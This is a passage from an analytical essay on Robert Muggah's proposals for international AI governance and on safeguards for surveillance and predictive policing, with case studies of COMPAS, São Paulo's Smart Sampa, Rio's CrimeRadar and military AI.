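| Framework for training data | Shared datasets and oversight of data pools (T20 brief) |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Technology envoy (2018) |

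The advisory body even used the term "regime complex", but many people were making similar proposals, so the overlap does not show that it borrowed from him. The main difference is that the advisory body wanted a small UN office to act as the "glue" between institutions, while the T20 brief gives the UN no particular role in its recommendations.

The General Assembly has since created the panel and the Dialogue. The panel corresponds to the IPCC half of Muggah's April suggestion, and an AFP report on SpaceDaily describes it as modelled on the IPCC. Governments have created nothing like the IAEA, the other half. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that the panel can give governments a shared basis of evidence only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy.

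The Dialogue is open to every state, as Muggah wanted in 2018, but it meets less often than the advisory body recommended, with ten months between its first session, in July 2026, and its second. The first round drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to the United Nations (2026). It ended with an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the participation of every country makes the Dialogue legitimate but also makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the minimum that all of them accept.

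The resolution that set up these two bodies did not create the global fund. So the UN has made more progress on discussion and evidence than on sharing resources, the purpose of the T20 brief's Forum.

Muggah does not appear to have commented publicly on the advisory body, the panel or the Dialogue.

### Objections to governing AI through the UN

Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that the UN should update its existing bodies rather than create an AI agency. AI raises separate problems in arms control, human rights and development, and he doubts that one organisation could handle them all. He also thinks the IAEA is a poor model, because governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, while experts still dispute the long-term risks of AI. The AI industry is also easier to enter than the nuclear industry, and private firms play a much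 larger part in it. He proposes that UN agencies write voluntary frameworks and advise countries that lack expertise.

Muggah could accept most of this, since it is close to what he and Kavanagh recommended in 2018, and the T20 brief also rejects a single agency. The objection applies mainly to his April 2024 article.

Nabil's alternative has a gap, though. The advisory body found that many UN agencies deal with some aspect of AI but that none covers it comprehensively. One general-purpose model might help with hacking, fraud and weapons, and no single agency would be responsible for it. Nabil also overstates how open the most advanced part of the field is. Training the strongest models takes enormous computing power, so inspectors would have fewer sites to visit than he implies.

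The bigger obstacle to inspection is political. In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out that the United States can regulate its own companies if it wants to and has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China, they write, cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned.

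Others think that seeking global rules is a mistake. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* argues for accepting that the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries are writing incompatible rules. On this view, the decisions that matter will be made where people use AI, in banks, hospitals and city governments.

This describes well where much of the work happens, and Muggah wrote in April 2024 that most action was regional, national or local. But fragmentation is harder on startups and small countries. A startup in Nairobi cannot hire lawyers for every market as a large company can, and a small country that writes its own rules has little power to make a foreign developer follow them.

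Some positions fall in between. Chatham House recommended "splintering to scale", in which small groups test solutions and larger gatherings adopt the ones that work. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, sees a distributed system already emerging, as different forums agree on using AI for shared problems without demanding uniform regulation. Both views fit the regime complex well, but under either, poorer countries may again arrive after others have settled the details.

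Wilkinson and colleagues are more pessimistic about diplomacy in general. They argue that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over a system. Their precedents include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the 2008 financial crisis, which led to new banking rules and the Financial Stability Board.

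They recommend that governments prepare before a crisis by drafting treaties, giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency roles and setting up private channels with one another. They base this on their case studies, in which crisis responses worked best when governments could use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. They also warn that unprepared countries will have policy imposed on them.

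This is probably the best argument for the UN bodies, even though they are weak now. A panel that governments already trust could quickly establish what had gone wrong, and the Dialogue would give poorer countries a place to respond. However, neither body can shut down a model or inspect a company, and Wilkinson and colleagues judge that no international institution yet seems well suited to handle an AI crisis.

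Schoemaker recounts in The Global that three proposals competed for governments' attention within two weeks in July 2026. The UN held its first Dialogue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded American standards body to vet the most advanced models before they reached the US market. Xi Jinping presented a new China-led cooperation body aimed at the Global South. The United States was already leading Pax Silica, a coalition on chips, computing and critical minerals whose membership depends on political alignment.

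All of these could be parts of a regime complex. The weakness of such an arrangement is that institutions overlap and none is in charge, so powerful states can take each question to the forum that suits them. The United States rejected global governance of AI at the UN and then won agreement to its own principles at the G20. China does something similar. Xi presented China's own body, and six weeks later at Chapel Hill the country's vice-minister of commerce supported the UN as the main channel for AI standards, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

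Smaller countries can do this too, but they have fewer diplomats and less to bargain with. Muggah and his co-authors call the regime complex "messy" but don't discuss who benefits from the mess. Their Forum might help smaller countries a little, since countries that share data and computing would depend less on either power. Smaller countries would probably gain more by negotiating as regional groups.

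## Limits on surveillance, predictive policing and military AI

Muggah's plans for the UN and the G20 mostly concern who makes the rules for AI. His views on what the rules should restrict appear mainly in his work on surveillance and policing, and were strongly influenced by software his own institute built. He has written much less about military AI.

### The case for precaution

In their March 2023 Project Syndicate column, Muggah, Seiler and LaForge called stronger surveillance by authoritarian governments the most obvious risk of predictive tools. They added that even well-meaning democratic governments, companies and charities can do harm with these tools, because flawed design and biased data lead to discrimination and breaches of privacy.

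They then turned to the precautionary principle, which comes largely from environmental policy. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, governments adopted a mild version, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. Stricter versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a technology. The column's version is strict, since it advises against deploying powerful algorithms whose effects are disputed or unknown. In 2018 Muggah and Kavanagh had explained the principle only as "avoid doing unintentional harm", which rules out very little.

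The column also cites a call for moratoriums by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. Michelle Bachelet, who then held the post, asked in September 2021 for a pause in the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights, until adequate safeguards exist. She also wanted governments to ban any application that cannot comply with human rights law. The column omits the condition about serious risk, so her request sounds broader than it was. The moratorium would not affect a translation app, for example. Muggah and his co-authors cite the call with approval, but they don't list the systems they would suspend or explain who would decide whether the safeguards were adequate.

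### Two disputed examples

The column's example of authoritarian surveillance is China's social-credit system, which it describes as giving every person in the country a score. Many journalists wrote this at the time, but researchers who studied the Chinese regulations found no such national score. The system is a patchwork of official records and blacklists, much of it aimed at companies. People who defy a court order to pay a debt can lose the right to buy plane and high-speed train tickets. Officials put people on these lists for things they have already done, which involves little prediction or AI.

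China's pandemic health codes, shown as a colour on a phone, determined whether people could travel or even leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) recount in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them travelling to a protest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian nevertheless think AI helps autocrats less than people assume. They imagine a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If officials made the system less sensitive, they would miss more real threats. They accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect and only need to find that person.

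The arithmetic is sound but only partly reassuring. A government that doesn't mind detaining innocent people can tolerate many false alarms, at least until the public turns against it.

The column's American example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. According to the column, it "erroneously determined" that Black defendants were at far greater risk of reoffending than white defendants. *Future Crime*, an Igarapé paper by Aguirre, Badran and Muggah (2019), had also called the tool biased, citing a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who had no new charge within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

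The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups, because about six in ten high scorers in each group went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct. Suppose that groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and that 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend. A tool finds 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It will wrongly flag 200 of the 500 people in group A who will not reoffend, or 40%, but only 120 of the 700 in group B, or 17%. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that no imperfect tool can make all three percentages equal across groups that reoffend at different rates.

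So the word "erroneously" is too simple. Black defendants in the Florida data were charged again more often, though charges partly reflect where the police patrol. The dispute is about which kind of error courts should try to equalise, which is a political choice that a moratorium while researchers gather more evidence would not settle.

### Facial recognition in São Paulo

The T20 Brasil brief of 2024 cites São Paulo as an example of the danger of imported tools. According to the brief, the city deployed facial recognition and predictive policing tools developed in the United States, amid concerns that they could worsen racial and social discrimination. The brief doesn't name the tools. São Paulo's state government did adopt an American system, Detecta, which Microsoft had developed with the New York police. The city's main programme is Smart Sampa, a camera network that uses facial recognition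 to look for wanted people.

Smart Sampa has sent 3,629 fugitives back to prison and helped police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*. The programme's website has a running counter called the "prisômetro". Arrest counts don't show how many innocent people the cameras flagged, or how many of the fugitives the police would have found anyway. Miguel (2026), in *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*, complained that nobody can tell whether the technology repeats racist policing, because the system is a "black box".

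The brief had not discussed the kind of leak that hit the programme in October 2026, when the news site UOL found 181 logins and passwords exposed, along with personal details of more than 6,000 security agents (Crobelatti, *Conselho Nacional de Direitos Humanos pede suspensão do Smart Sampa*, 2026). The leak opened access to 58,000 cameras for 11 months, and the city blamed a single agent (The Rio Times, *Smart Sampa Leak Exposes 58,000 Cameras*, 2026). Brazil's National Human Rights Council asked for the programme to be suspended. In November the police opened an inquiry into a city guard whom they suspected of leaking logins (The Rio Times, *São Paulo Guard Probed Over Camera Leak*, 2026).

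The leak had little to do with where the software came from, since a guard can leak the password to a Brazilian system as easily as to an American one. The Brazilian Report's *São Paulo left the keys to surveillance network lying around* (2026) blamed the city for adopting mass facial recognition faster than it learned to protect the data. National law also offered little protection. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* (2024) found that Brazil's data protection law largely exempts public security, and that almost forty Brazilian cities had begun to deploy facial recognition without specific legislation.

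Muggah's Task Force decided that it would not focus on data collection and privacy. *Global Task Force on Predictive Analytics for Security and Sustainable Development* (Muggah, Seiler and LaForge, 2024), the group's technical notes, explains that time was short and others were already working on these issues. This was a reasonable way to divide the work, but it left out the issues that went wrong in São Paulo.

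### The safeguards in the 2024 primer

The Igarapé Institute's April 2024 primer is milder than the column. It warns that AI outputs can be inaccurate, and that arrests or legal decisions that rely on them may put innocent people at risk. Its policy options for governments include monitoring or restricting AI in law enforcement, limiting facial recognition, requiring developers to share datasets or algorithms with auditors or the public, and establishing who is accountable for specific harms. The primer also recommends testing systems for security and monitoring them once they are in use.

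The list of options does not include a moratorium, and "limit" is so vague that a city could comply by writing a policy for cameras it already runs.

The technical notes are more specific about purchasing. Muggah and colleagues advise governments to include minimum ethical standards in their calls for bids and to reject any technology that falls short. They also want better evidence of results from vendors and independent certification for specific uses. Purchasing requirements are probably the most practical of the safeguards, because a city has the most influence over a supplier before it signs a contract. Penalties in the contract can help later. São Paulo's Smart Sampa contract, for example, provides for fines for unmet obligations (Machado da Costa, 2026, *Falhas no Smart Sampa expõem Sentinelx e contrato de R$ 588 milhões*).

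Human control is the safeguard most people agree on. Guterres told the first Global Dialogue in July 2026 that in policing and other high-stakes decisions "machines can inform, but humans must decide", according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). Human control works only if the officer has the time and confidence to overrule the machine. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human checks create a backlog of alerts, which removes much of the speed that made the technology attractive.

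### CrimeRadar

Igarapé itself developed crime-prediction software, CrimeRadar, with two companies, Via Science and Mosaico, and launched it in August 2016 during the Rio Olympics. Muggah (2017) described the software in *What happens when we can predict crimes before they happen?* It processed more than 14 million official crime records going back to 2010. It used mathematics from the study of earthquakes, on the theory that one crime makes others nearby more likely, much as an earthquake produces aftershocks. Users saw a map of greater Rio, coloured from green to red by the risk of crime at each hour and day of the week.

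Most predictive policing systems serve the police, but CrimeRadar was for the public. Muggah knew that it could still encourage heavier or biased policing of some areas. The developers therefore kept the map fairly coarse and removed personal information and unreliable data, including data from chronically under-serviced areas. This probably made the tool less useful to people living in those areas. Muggah also called for independent audits of algorithms and data. His evidence that CrimeRadar helped people was a survey of dozens of users.

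By 2019 Igarapé had stopped updating the public map and was developing a version for police patrols with the state police of Santa Catarina, in southern Brazil. *Future Crime*, by Aguirre and colleagues, acknowledges that such software is poor at predicting domestic violence, which seldom clusters in particular places, and that it can create a feedback loop. The software sends officers to a neighbourhood, the officers record more crime because they are there, and the software uses those records to send them back. Including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Aguirre and colleagues therefore wanted the police to label which incidents came from residents and which from officers on patrol.

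They also tabulated results from 13 places, only two of which had randomised trials. The trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no evidence that the software reduced crime. The one in Los Angeles found an average reduction of 7.4%, but the founders of the company that sold the software ran the trial. The two Latin American cities in the table, Santiago and La Plata, reported excellent results without any formal evaluation.

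Igarapé planned its own randomised trial in Santa Catarina for 2020, to measure crime, response times and public trust in the police. It also planned to require every police department that used the software to meet transparency standards and let outsiders examine the algorithm. The passage on CrimeRadar in the Task Force's 2024 notes repeats the call for trials but gives no result from this one.

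This history gives Muggah a stake in the idea that police can use prediction responsibly. The institute's web summary of the 2019 paper is titled *Artificial intelligence can improve policing*, which overstates the evidence in the paper. But the experience also made him a better critic, since few others who write about AI principles have had to decide which crime records to throw away.

It also shows a problem with the 2023 column. Nobody knew CrimeRadar's effects in 2016, so a strict precautionary rule would have kept it offline. The same rule would have stopped the Santa Catarina trial, because the police cannot test software without using it. Muggah could resolve this by allowing small, supervised trials and opposing wider use until the results are known. He and his co-authors don't state this rule, though it would fit most of what they recommend.

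### The cost of waiting

The main objection to strict precaution is that delay can also do harm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. In 2017 Muggah estimated that Rio had roughly 1,000 murders a year, so a tool that prevented even a few per cent of them would save dozens of lives. The T20 Brasil brief later raised the objection in more general terms, warning of missed use.

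For predictive policing the objection is fairly weak, because there is little good evidence that the tools reduce crime. It is stronger for Smart Sampa, because the arrests of fugitives are a concrete benefit that the city would partly lose during a suspension. It is strongest for tools that advise people who are free to ignore them. A farmer who gets bad advice from an app can stop using it, but a person whom a camera misidentifies may spend a night in a cell without having agreed to the risk. Governments could reasonably demand much more proof before they use AI to decide whom to arrest than before they use it to forecast rain.

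### Military AI

Muggah's comments on military AI are brief. In 2018 Muggah and Kavanagh described most technologies as dual use, with both peaceful and harmful applications. They warned of a race to dominate new technologies, including AI, and in some cases to weaponize them, and they called the potential for miscalculation "real". They wanted governments to redouble their efforts on autonomous lethal weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They did not propose a ban or treaty terms, and they thought the UN would have to "tread very delicately" because the great powers saw these technologies as part of their strategy. The T20 brief lists weaponization among the valid risks of AI but doesn't discuss it.

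The concern about dual use has held up. According to Global Issues, powerful AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield by July 2026.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, and a UN expert group has had a mandate since 2024 to draft elements of an agreement. In November 2026 governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules, but have not decided whether they will be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.
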